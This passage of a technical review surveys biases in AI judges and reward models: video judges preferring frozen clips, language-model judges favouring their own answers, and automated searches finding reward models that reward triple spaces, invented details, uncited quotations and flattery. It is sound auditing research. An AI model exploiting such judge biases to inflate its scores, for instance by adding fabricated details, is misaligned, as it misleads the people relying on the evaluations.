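HPSv3 picked the more conventional picture so often that it did worse than chance at choosing the one the user wanted. BLIP and CLIP, the image–text models from which several of the older judges were built, did best, so such models were able to follow the prompts. The prompts combined lighting and colour with features such as emotion and realism, so the results do not show how much any single attribute contributed.

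*Position* isolates one of those features, emotion. It used an image editor to turn happy pictures into angry, fearful and sad ones, with everything else meant to stay the same. When the prompt specified the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the matching picture in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 70%, 64% and 88% for HPSv2. Only the unhappy versions had been edited, so editing flaws may have lowered their scores, but that would hardly explain why HPSv3 did so much worse than HPSv2 on the same pictures.

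HPSv3 also undervalued 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects. Each was paired with a clean, computer-generated picture made from a caption that described the same content but left out the effect. Although the judge's prompt specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was around 8 points for extreme exposure and 13.2 for the look of degraded film. Part of the difference in scores may reflect other differences between a photograph and a generated picture.

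The evidence from art is weaker. *Position* reports that Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23, while polished AI pictures can reach 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings average 5.86, which would put them tenth of 12 on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators. But the paintings and the generators' pictures had different prompts, and under the Bradley–Terry model only score differences between outputs for the same prompt are meaningful. A low score for a painting is also not an error if the judge is meant to predict what most people would pick. *Position* accepts that these judges do what their developers intended, but objects to that goal.

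### Clean slow clips against lively flawed ones

For video, *DenseDPO* traces a preference for stillness to the people who label the data. They usually compare two clips that a generator made from different random noise. Generators produce clean slow clips more easily than clean fast ones, so one clip may be flawless but almost static, while the other has the requested movement but distorted limbs. Labellers often choose the almost static clip.

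The main evidence comes from a generator trained on about 10,000 such choices. Its score for the amount of movement fell from 83.7 to 72.6 on a set of prompts about human action. The researchers then made new pairs by partly covering a real video with noise and having the generator restore it twice, so that both clips kept roughly the same movement and differed mainly in visual details. Training on a similar number of these pairs, with the same method, lowered the score only to 80.0. The original way of making pairs therefore seems to account for most of the lost movement.

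A judge can learn the same preference. In the frozen-clip test described earlier, VisionReward preferred the frozen version to the original 68% to 71% of the time, depending on which frame the researchers repeated. VideoReward did so only 18% to 20% of the time. *DenseDPO* attributes the difference to how the two judges combine their ratings. VideoReward gives every aspect equal weight, whereas VisionReward fits its weights to people's overall choices, which correlated negatively with the movement of objects and positively with smoothness.

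### The same clip with less motion

Li, Gao and colleagues asked 25 people to compare edited videos with versions that had lost some of their motion. The raters cast 500 votes on which of two clips better carried out an editing instruction. They chose the original in 96% of votes against the mild stutter described earlier, which repeats every second frame, in 98% against the stronger stutter, and in every vote against a fake whose motion came from another video.

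The judges did much worse. The following figures come from 120 edited videos and compare the original with one altered version at a time.

| Judge | Prefers original to mild stutter | Prefers original to frozen clip |
|---|---|---|
| Composite of standard measures | 6% | 1% |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 11% | 7% |
| VideoReward, overall | 35% | 43% |
| VideoScore | 58% | 50% |

The composite, devised by the researchers, combines match to the instruction, preservation of the source video and consistency over time. One of its consistency measures compares neighbouring frames. Repeated frames match perfectly, so this measure rises from 0.869 for the original to 1 for a frozen clip, and the composite favours stillness by construction. VideoReward's motion-quality score comes from a trained model, yet it favours frozen clips nearly as strongly. VideoScore chooses between the original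 and frozen clips almost at chance, which suggests that it does not detect the missing motion and does not particularly favour stillness.

Claude Opus 4.8, a general vision-language model, did better on the extreme case of frozen clips. Rating another set of edits from 1 to 7, it gave frozen clips an average of 3.71 and the originals 5.29. But it gave clips with a mild stutter 5.38, so it could recognise a frozen clip and still overlook a loss of motion that people noticed at once.

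VideoReward preferred the original to a frozen clip about 80% of the time in *DenseDPO*, but only 43% of the time in the study by Li, Gao and colleagues. The videos may explain the difference, since *DenseDPO* used clips generated from text and the other study used the output of eight video-editing systems. If some of those edits flickered, freezing them would have removed a flaw along with the motion. Running both sets of videos through the same test would show whether the choice of videos caused the difference.

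People's choices in the two studies are compatible, because a viewer who values motion can still reject a clip whose motion is flawed. Suppose a viewer gives a clip one point for each unit of motion and subtracts two for each flaw. A slow clip with one unit of motion and no flaws scores 1, while a lively clip with three units of motion and two flaws scores −1, so the viewer chooses the slow one. Freezing the lively clip without repairing its flaws lowers its score to −4, so the viewer prefers the original to the frozen version.

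A judge trained only on comparisons in which motion and flaws usually appear together can fit the labels by penalising motion. It will then make mistakes when two videos have the same flaws and differ only in motion.

The human votes cover less than the judges' scores do. Twenty of the 30 source clips came from a single in-house editing system, and the raters never compared an original with a fully frozen clip. Video editing also gives motion a clear standard, since an instruction to change someone's coat implies that the person should keep walking. A request for a new video of a mountain at dawn may leave the amount of movement open, so a preference for a calm clip would be harder to call a bias.

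None of these tests covers judges of speech or music, though Xu cites a finding that a model for scoring music used genre as a proxy for quality.

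## Judges that favour their own or familiar writing

Developers sometimes use an AI model to compare outputs that include its own. A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own outputs more than their quality warrants. This bias can extend to outputs from the same family of models, such as when one version of Llama judges another. An auditor cannot test for it with ordinary matched pairs, because no edit can change who wrote a text while keeping everything else the same.

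### A high mark may be deserved

How often a judge prefers its own answers depends on their quality as well as on its bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all eight answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's in 99.4% of comparisons, but the panel as a whole also ranked its answers best. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer in only 30.2% of comparisons, but it still ranked that answer higher than the other judges did.

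One remedy is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Let *r*ₖⱼ be the rank that judge *k* gives to the answer written by model *j*, where 1 is best, and let *J* be the number of judges. The bias of judge *j* on one question is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kj} \;-\; r_{jj}$$

Suppose four models answer a question and each ranks all four answers. Model A puts its own answer first, and the others put it second, third and fourth. The average of the others' ranks is 3, so A's bias is 3 − 1 = 2 places. If the others had also put A's answer first, the bias would be zero, although A's own ranking would be the same.

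Using ranks also removes differences in strictness between judges. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of rival answers, so it evidently scored strictly in general. *Play Favorites* (2025) proposes keeping scores and using a regression to account for systematic differences between judges.

### Eight models ranking medical answers

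The medical study used 620 real questions from practising US physicians. The judges saw the answers in random order and without names. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The average ranks below are derived from the published win rates and biases.

| Model | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other seven | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
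| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Ansari and colleagues conclude that self-preference depends on the judge and not on how good its answers are, but this is hard to establish from rankings. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded one place. An erratic judge pulls every answer towards the middle of its ranking, which raises its own answer if that answer is weak. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer 4.5th on average, and if the others placed it 7th, the judge would show a bias of 2.5 places without favouring itself. The small biases of the two Qwen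 models could come from such noise.

Noise cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers close to the top. The other judges ranked them near the middle, where random ranking would also have put them.

The outside judges were also contestants, which slightly inflates the average bias. A judge that moves its own answer up one place pushes another answer down one, so if every judge did this, the average bias would be 1.14 instead of 1. By that reasoning, the average of 1.22 corresponds to a shift of about 1.07 places.

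When Ansari and colleagues removed the five marking criteria, the average bias was still 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions, so the criteria did not cause it. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. The study lacks a human standard because the physicians' review is incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly rates its own answers higher than the other judges do, but only that review could show whether it overrates them or the others underrate them.

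### Subtracting the verdicts of control judges

Mikhailov and colleagues had human labels for their seven-language benchmark. For comparisons that included an answer from a generator related to the judge, they calculated how much more often the judge chose that answer than people did. They then subtracted the corresponding excess for six control judges from other families.

Suppose people choose the related generator's answer 50% of the time, the judge 65% and the control judges 58%. The result is (65 − 50) − (58 − 50) = 7 points. The human figure cancels out whenever all the judges rate the same comparisons, so the measure mainly compares judges with one another. If people had chosen the answer 70% of the time, the result would still be 7 points, even though the judge would then choose it less often than people do.

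Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and generator were positive. The last column compares the generator's average answer length with that of the four other generators in the same languages.

| Judge | Related generator | Self-preference (points) | Length of the generator's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 | Shortest |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 | Longest |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini (itself) | +10.0 | Longest |
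| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 | Shortest |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 | Shortest |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 | Second shortest |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B (itself) | −3.2 | Middle |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3-70B | +5.3 | Longest |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | −1.3 | Middle |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | +6.2 | Longest |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | +5.3 | Middle |
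| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-70B | +5.2 | Longest |

Length may explain much of this. GPT-4o-mini, the judge with the strongest preference for long answers, favoured its own long answers and disfavoured GPT-4's short ones. In English, the only language with answers from GPT-4, GPT-5 chose the longer answer less often than people did, and it favoured GPT-4's answers. The three Llama judges leaned towards long English answers, and Llama-3-70B wrote the longest.

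The Claude results do not fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 generally chose longer answers more often than people did, but it favoured two related models whose answers were short. Its two rows are therefore the table's best evidence of a preference for writing from related models, though some other shared feature, such as tone, could be responsible.

Across all twelve combinations, self-preference averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety.

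### Bias or inability to judge

When no human labels exist, researchers can substitute the verdicts of other models. For open-ended tasks, including general instructions and translation, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The paper subtracted the share of wins these three gave a model from the share the model gave itself. On 100 pairs, the three models' combined verdict matched human annotators 74% of the time. Two judges choosing independently with the same overall win rates would have agreed about 54% of the time, so the substitute is informative but far from perfect.

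Subtracting the win rate given by outside judges from the one a judge gives itself can show that a judge that seems to favour its own answers does not. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers 52.3% of wins against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%. The three outside models gave them 54.5%, so Qwen's rating of its own answers was, if anything, too low.

Chen and colleagues found much more self-preference in small models. The chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B picked its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than outside judges did, and the 14B version 2.1 points more often. But a small model may be unable to identify the better answer. If outside judges pick its answers 8% of the time and it chooses at random, it will pick its own 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 42 points.

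Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation on cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference. If the judge chooses its own losing answer with 40% probability and the other model's with 38% probability, self-preference can explain only the difference of 2 percentage points.

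They applied this correction to the data that Chen and colleagues had released. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 models on general instructions.

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

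The smallest model chose almost at random, regardless of who had written the answer. After the correction, the trend reverses and the larger models show more self-preference. This reversal calls for some caution because the replacement answers resemble the originals only in that both lost. A strong model's answer may have lost narrowly and its replacement badly, in which case the judge would be right to prefer its own answer.

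Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies with this control. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and the researchers estimate that uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average. Some self-preference remains, but less than the early literature suggested.

Judges can favour their own answers even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges check whether answers met requirements that a program could verify. They counted how often a judge passed an answer on a requirement that the answer had failed. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

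For simple instructions such as "no commas", most of the twelve judges had ratios between 1 and 1.5, and only two were significantly above 1. For programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20. It judged 97% of the tests correctly, so its error rate on other models' code was probably very low, and a modest error rate on its own code could produce a huge ratio. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may also misunderstand it when checking the code. Such a blind spot would raise the ratio without any favouritism. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the contrast between simple instructions and hard problems suggests that blind spots contribute.

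### Recognition, predictability and shared training

The earliest prominent explanation for self-preference was that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could identify their own news summaries, and that this ability correlated with self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reran this experiment as one of their four because early tests had not checked whether the favoured summaries were better. Pombal and colleagues later gave the correlation some support, also finding that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs.

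Judges do not seem to favour their own answers mainly because they recognise them. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every medical answer with the name of the model that wrote it, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. The labels should have increased the bias if recognition were the main cause, unless the judges had already recognised their own answers or became more careful once the names were visible.

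A second explanation is that a judge may favour its own writing because the text is predictable to it, even if it doesn't recognise the writing as its own. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word of a text, and its own outputs consist of words to which it assigns a high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that judges gave such predictable texts higher ratings than people did. A judge with this tendency would favour its own answers and similarly written answers from other sources.

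Shared training data could make two models write alike and judge alike. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, about the same difference as for their own answers alone. One of those two answers was the judge's own, so the average does not show how much judges favour the other model in their family.

Chen and colleagues manipulated style and training data directly. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote answers from Llama-3.1-8B and its 70B version in one "attractive" style, the excess credit that the 8B model gave itself over the 70B model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations. The Llama model's self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, and the Qwen model's fell from 2.1 to 1.1.

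Both results fit the idea that judges favour a familiar style, but both changes may also have made the competing answers more equal in quality. That alone would shrink the measured bias, even for a judge that chooses at random. Such a judge picks its own answers half the time, so if their win rate under the outside verdict rose from 31% to 43%, its apparent self-preference would fall from 19 points to 7. Repeating the experiments with the control from Roytburg and colleagues would separate the two effects.

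Chen and colleagues also measured attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words, in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each version gave its own answers more attention than the other version gave them. This difference might cause self-preference or merely accompany it.

### Familiar writing in reward models

A reward model outputs only a number, so it cannot favour its own writing. It may still favour writing typical of a particular language model, perhaps because that model's answers were often preferred in the reward model's training data. Fein and colleagues looked for such preferences in the five reward models they had tested for length and sycophancy biases.

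They first measured how probable a language model *m* considers an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, divided by the answer's size in bytes so that long and short answers are comparable:

$$s_m(y\mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

Every language model finds plain, common phrasing probable, so this number alone does not identify anyone's style. Fein and colleagues therefore subtracted the median value for a panel of nine other models:

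$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p$$

If model *m* assigns an answer a log-probability of −0.5 per byte and the panel's median is −0.6, the difference is +0.1, which means the answer is more typical of *m* than of the other models. The researchers calculated this difference for 4,800 answers from 24 models and correlated it with each reward model's scores.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had at least one of roughly 0.2 or more, and the largest was 0.37. As a rough guide, squaring these values shows that a correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in score rankings, and one of 0.37 for about 14%.

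| Reward model | Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B | Text typical of its own base model | Text typical of Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | Not in the panel | 0.16 |

All five reward models, including the two built on Llama, gave their highest scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. This would be surprising if reward models mainly favoured the style of their base model. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may be better, or it may resemble the winning answers in widely used preference data.

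DeBERTa scored text typical of Llama-2-7B higher, while the three Skywork models scored it lower, so quality cannot explain every correlation. Like the pooled correlations for length, these correlations may partly reflect differences between prompts. A stricter test would compare several answers to the same prompt, all equally good by some outside standard, and check whether the reward model still favours the one most typical of a particular language model.

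### Related image generators

No study appears to have tested whether image judges favour pictures from related generators. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) describes using multimodal models to judge generated images as "a more open area" than judging text. The question matters most for vision-language models whose developers also make image generators, since the judge and the generator may share training data.

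The medical study's design would carry over directly to images. Vision-language models from several companies would rank the same pictures, including one from each company's generator. The auditor would then compare how each company's model ranked its own company's picture with how the other models ranked it. The auditor would also need human rankings to show which models were right when they disagreed.

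## Searching for biases nobody has named

Every test described so far started from a suspicion, such as that judges favor long answers or attractive faces. Testing only for suspected biases can miss others. Fein and colleagues tested Skywork-Llama-8B (in full, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) for biases involving length, hedging, agreement, option order and writing style, but had no reason to check for a bias toward extra spaces between words. Wang and colleagues, who call the same model Skywork-V2-8B, found that bias on many kinds of prompt.

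They found this with an automated search that requires only submitting answers to the reward model and reading the scores.

### How the search works

Wang and colleagues searched 20 topics separately, including Python debugging, medical advice and conspiracy theories, because an attribute may raise a reward model's score in one setting and lower it in another. For each topic, a language model wrote the prompts, six open models answered them, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

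Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposed attributes that might explain the differences. The researchers had reversed the scores, so the attributes it listed as typical of bad answers were really typical of high-scoring ones. This steered it towards attributes that people might dislike. They also didn't tell it that the task concerned reward models, in case it listed known biases from its training data.

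A rewriting model then made matched pairs for each attribute. The search measured how much the attribute raised the reward model's score on average, and how often a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with the attribute. An attribute is a promising candidate for a bias if it raises the score but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time.

The search favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both score gain, where higher is better, and win rate with the reference judge, where lower is better. Suppose one attribute raises the score by 1 point and wins 40% of the judge's comparisons, while another raises it by 0.5 points and wins 10%. The first has the larger score gain and the second has the lower win rate, so both stay. A third attribute that raises the score by 0.4 points and wins 30% is worse than the second on both measures, so the search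 will probably drop it.

A language model wrote four variations of each survivor, and the cycle repeated. Over five rounds the search tested 320 attributes per topic.

With so many attempts, some attributes will look good by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the remaining candidates on held-out prompts, using three rewriting models instead of one, and set a stricter statistical threshold to account for the number of candidates. They also removed duplicates and any attributes they thought people wouldn't mind. They then tested the seventeen candidates left, from seven topics, on a final set of unseen prompts.

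### From a typo to triple spaces

The search found the preference for extra spaces using questions about politics. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the search added spelling mistakes as a candidate attribute and then went through three rounds of variation.

| Step | Attribute | Average change in score | Reference judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
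| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward model's score, so a search that kept only attributes that raised it would have dropped them. They probably survived because the reference judge almost never chose them, which made them hard to beat on that measure. The drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may mean little, since each figure comes from a batch of at most 32 prompts.

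On the final prompts, triple spaces raised the score by 1.16 points on average, but the reference judge preferred the spaced version only 2% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1.16-point advantage gives an answer a 76% chance of beating an otherwise equal one.

The preference depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the spaces clearly raised the score on 11 and clearly lowered it on seven. The effects ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average across topics was only 0.07 points, so an audit that pooled them would have found almost no effect.

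### What the final test confirmed

Ten of the 17 candidates were attributes that the reward model favoured and the reference judge disfavoured, with both effects statistically significant. These figures are averages over the three rewriting models.

| Topic | Attribute added | Change in score | Reference judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | +1.21 | 13% |
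| The model's consciousness | Explanations of technical terms in brackets | +1.72 | 34% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to "continuously learn" | +0.79 | 12% |
| Politics | Opening that claims unbiased analysis by an AI | +1.27 | 39% |
| Politics | Triple spaces between words | +1.16 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for the user's vigilance | +0.56 | 22% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.82 | 21% |
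| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | +1.21 | 33% |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | +1.47 | 20% |
| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | +1.19 | 34% |

The evidence for two of the ten attributes is weaker than for the rest. Wang and colleagues passed an attribute if the effect appeared with at least two of the three rewriting models, but they applied this rule separately to the reward model and the reference judge. For "encouragement to gather evidence" and "common mistakes that get people caught", only one rewriting model produced pairs on which the reward model clearly favoured the attribute and the reference judge disliked it.

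The seven failures include some plausible biases. For example, the reward model added about 0.9 points for ending an answer to a Python question with "Hope this helps!", while the reference judge was exactly neutral. The phrase failed because the search requires the reference judge to penalize an attribute, so it may overlook biases towards harmless filler.

Using three rewriting models eliminated other candidates. In requests for TikTok ideas, long bullet points raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 points with the other two models. The search used only GPT-5 mini, and 12 of the 17 candidates had their largest effect with it, so the search had partly selected attributes that suited GPT-5 mini's way of editing.

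The labels in the table may also be too specific. Wang and colleagues published three sample pairs for the uncited quotations and three for the mistakes that get people caught. In all six, the original answer is a refusal or a statement that something can't be confirmed. In one, the original only declines to help, and the rewrite adds advice about what gives people away. The reward model may score a bare refusal higher when any text is added. Adding a neutral sentence of similar length to the same refusals would test this.

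The case study on invented details avoids this problem. After the search turned up uncited quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader attribute by hand, covering specific but false details about an event that never happened. They told the rewriting models not to change whether an answer was a refusal. The false details raised the score by 2.52 points, but the reference judge preferred them only 16% of the time. The researchers suggest that such a preference may help explain why language models become more convincing during training without becoming more accurate. A similar candidate from the search, falsely claiming to have looked something up, was not significant for either model.

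### Repeated rounds and planted biases

Wang and colleagues compared their five-round search with a three-round version and a flat search that tested all its candidates at once. Each version tested 320 attributes per topic. To compare the results, the researchers added up the strengths of the biases found and reduced the credit for near-duplicates:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i R(A_i)\,\bigl(1 - \max_{j<i} s_{ij}\bigr)$$

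Here *R*(*A*ᵢ) is the average amount by which attribute *A*ᵢ raises the reward model's score, *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between two attributes' descriptions, and the attributes are ordered from strongest to weakest. If an attribute raises the score by 2 points but its description has a similarity of 0.9 to that of a stronger attribute, it adds only 0.2. The five-round search did best overall and the flat search worst, but the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced attributes that passed validation.

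To estimate how much the search misses, the researchers planted biases in the scores by giving answers a bonus or penalty for three attributes (openings such as "Sure", section headers and lists). They then added random noise and checked whether the first step of the search proposed the right attribute. It often did, even when the noise almost hid the bias, and it did best when only some of the sampled answers had the attribute.

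Wang and colleagues conclude that the search has probably not missed any obvious and pervasive bias. The test is less informative about unusual biases. A language model might propose openings, headers and lists without using the scores, which would explain why it still found them when the scores carried almost no signal. The test also covered only the first step of the search, which can't propose an attribute that no sampled answer contains. The search found triple spaces, for example, only because it started from a typo.

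### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to explain a reward model's individual scoring decisions. This model reads a prompt and two scored answers, then lists behaviours that might have earned the higher score. The researchers first train it to imitate explanations from GPT-4o, then test its suggestions on the reward model and train it to prefer the ones that pass.

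In each test, a rewriting model adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. In one example, the prompt asked why cattle can fly and the proposed behaviour was answering directly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and removing the direct opening from the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. But the weaker answer had implied that cattle have wings, so the added sentence also countered an error, and some of the gain may have been justified.

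For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, 43–45% of the trained model's explanations passed both parts of the test, compared with 38% of GPT-4o's and 19% of those from an older method that picks attributes from a fixed list. If edits moved the score up or down at random, at most 25% would pass, so the older method did no better than chance by this measure.

To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of answers. They kept an explanation for a pair only if the reward model disagreed with the human preference and the explanation passed both parts of the test. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining explanations, leaving six potential biases.

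| Bias | What it adds to an answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | The same content at greater length |
| Polished prestige style | Formal, refined or technical wording |
| Contextual mirroring | Details the user has already given |
| Scope broadening | Related matters nobody asked about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Stronger wording, such as "should" instead of "can" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | A precise range or confidence figure |

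A single test for a broad category such as "confidence" might find no bias, because the reward model seems to favour both firmer wording and precise statements of doubt, and the two effects could cancel out.

Most of the six resemble known biases, perhaps because the researchers trained their model to look for those. The instructions for the first stage of training named unnecessary length, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts, and some training pairs came from Bharadwaj and colleagues' study of length, jargon and flattery. Wang and colleagues kept such hints out of their instructions, which may be why they found something as odd as triple spaces.

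The evidence is also limited. If RM-Mistral-7B agreed with the human choice on three-quarters of the 50 pairs, the evidence for all six biases would come from about a dozen disagreements. Some of the "human" preferences may be an AI's, since most of the study's other pairs came from UltraFeedback, where an AI labeled the preferences.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also avoid a fixed list of biases by using the reward model to find its own failures. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to describe a general bias from individual failures found this way.

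### Correct answers instead of a reference judge

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in AI judges without relying on another judge's preferences. The method starts with seven known biases. A "teacher" model rewrites wrong or inferior answers to exploit one of them, and the judge under test compares each rewritten answer with the better one and explains its choice. When the judge picks the worse answer, it has to elaborate on its reasoning, and the teacher looks for new biases in that elaboration. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it to the wrong answers in JudgeBench makes the judge err more often.

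The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, and adding them raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. These counts are probably too high, because any increase in errors, however small, qualified an attribute as a bias, so an attribute with no effect could pass about half the time by chance. Lai and colleagues also measured the average increase on the same questions they had used to select the biases, which inflates it. With three different teachers, the count for Llama-3.1-8B was 29, 19 and 9.

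Length explains part of the effect. In a separate check on RewardBench, the rewritten answers raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when the researchers cut them to their original length. Shortening the answers also removes content, so the share of the effect due to length is uncertain.

The method also depends on the judge's explanations of its choices, so it could easily miss biases that the judge does not mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) changes the input and checks whether the decision changes, specifically to find biases that models do not mention in their reasoning.

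### When the reference judge has the same bias

The search by Wang and colleagues misses any bias that the reward model and the reference judge share, and a preference for formatting is likely one of them. Skywork-V2-8B favours bold type. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may do the same, since Soumik found that its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, strongly preferred formatted text. If so, the search would treat bold type as an improvement and discard it as a candidate bias. None of the 17 candidates concerns bold type or headings, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

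The risk for sycophancy is harder to assess. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, including an earlier Claude model, favoured agreeable answers much more than people did. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 penalised praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance. A reference judge might penalise blatant flattery and still miss milder forms.

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of reference judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable and broadly shares human values, and they publish sample pairs so that readers can check. These checks can show that a reported bias is not a flaw. For instance, the reference judge usually ruled against suggesting professional help to a distressed user, which some people may find considerate. But readers cannot use the samples to find a bias that the search discarded in an early round.

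The reference judge may also favour its own family's writing. For 11 of the 17 candidates, it favoured the added attribute most when Claude Haiku 4.5 had done the rewriting. Haiku may make better edits, but the difference affected the results for both of the weaker biases in the table of ten, where the judge favoured Haiku's versions and disfavoured the other two models' versions.

Repeating the search with a reference judge from another company would help identify preferences peculiar to one judge. It would not correct for preferences that most AI judges share, which seem to include formatting and agreement. The auditor needs verified answers or human choices to correct for those.

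Human choices would help most if the auditor collected them before the reference judge had removed any attributes. The auditor could take the ten attributes that the reward model rewards most on a topic, regardless of how the reference judge rates them, and show people 100 matched pairs for each. With three votes per pair, that would take 3,000 votes per topic. The raters would also need clear instructions about what counts as quality. For an attribute such as triple spaces, a few raters would be enough.

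### Image and video judges

No published search of this kind appears to cover image or video judges. Mannering and colleagues chose their 40 facial attributes in advance, and Abdel Magid and colleagues set out to study demographic bias. Yuan and colleagues noticed the contrasting preferences of HPSv2 and PickScore by looking at pictures from the generators they had trained. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes the closest automated method, but it looks for natural-sounding prompts that bring out demographic biases in image generators, not in the judges that score their pictures.

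An auditor could adapt the approach of Wang and colleagues by having a vision-language model compare high- and low-scoring pictures for the same prompt to propose attributes, then using an image editor to make the matched pairs. The main difficulty is that the vision-language model may not detect what the judge responds to. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, rated stuttering videos about as highly as the originals, so it would probably neither propose stutter as an attribute nor penalise it. The auditor could supplement the model's proposals with computed measures, such as brightness, colour saturation and the difference between successive frames, and have people judge the resulting pairs.

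## Finding the bias in the preference data

Searching a trained reward model for biases can show that it favours triple spaces, but not where that preference came from. Reward models learn from preference pairs, so an auditor with the pairs can look for the source of a bias there, even before anyone trains a judge on them.

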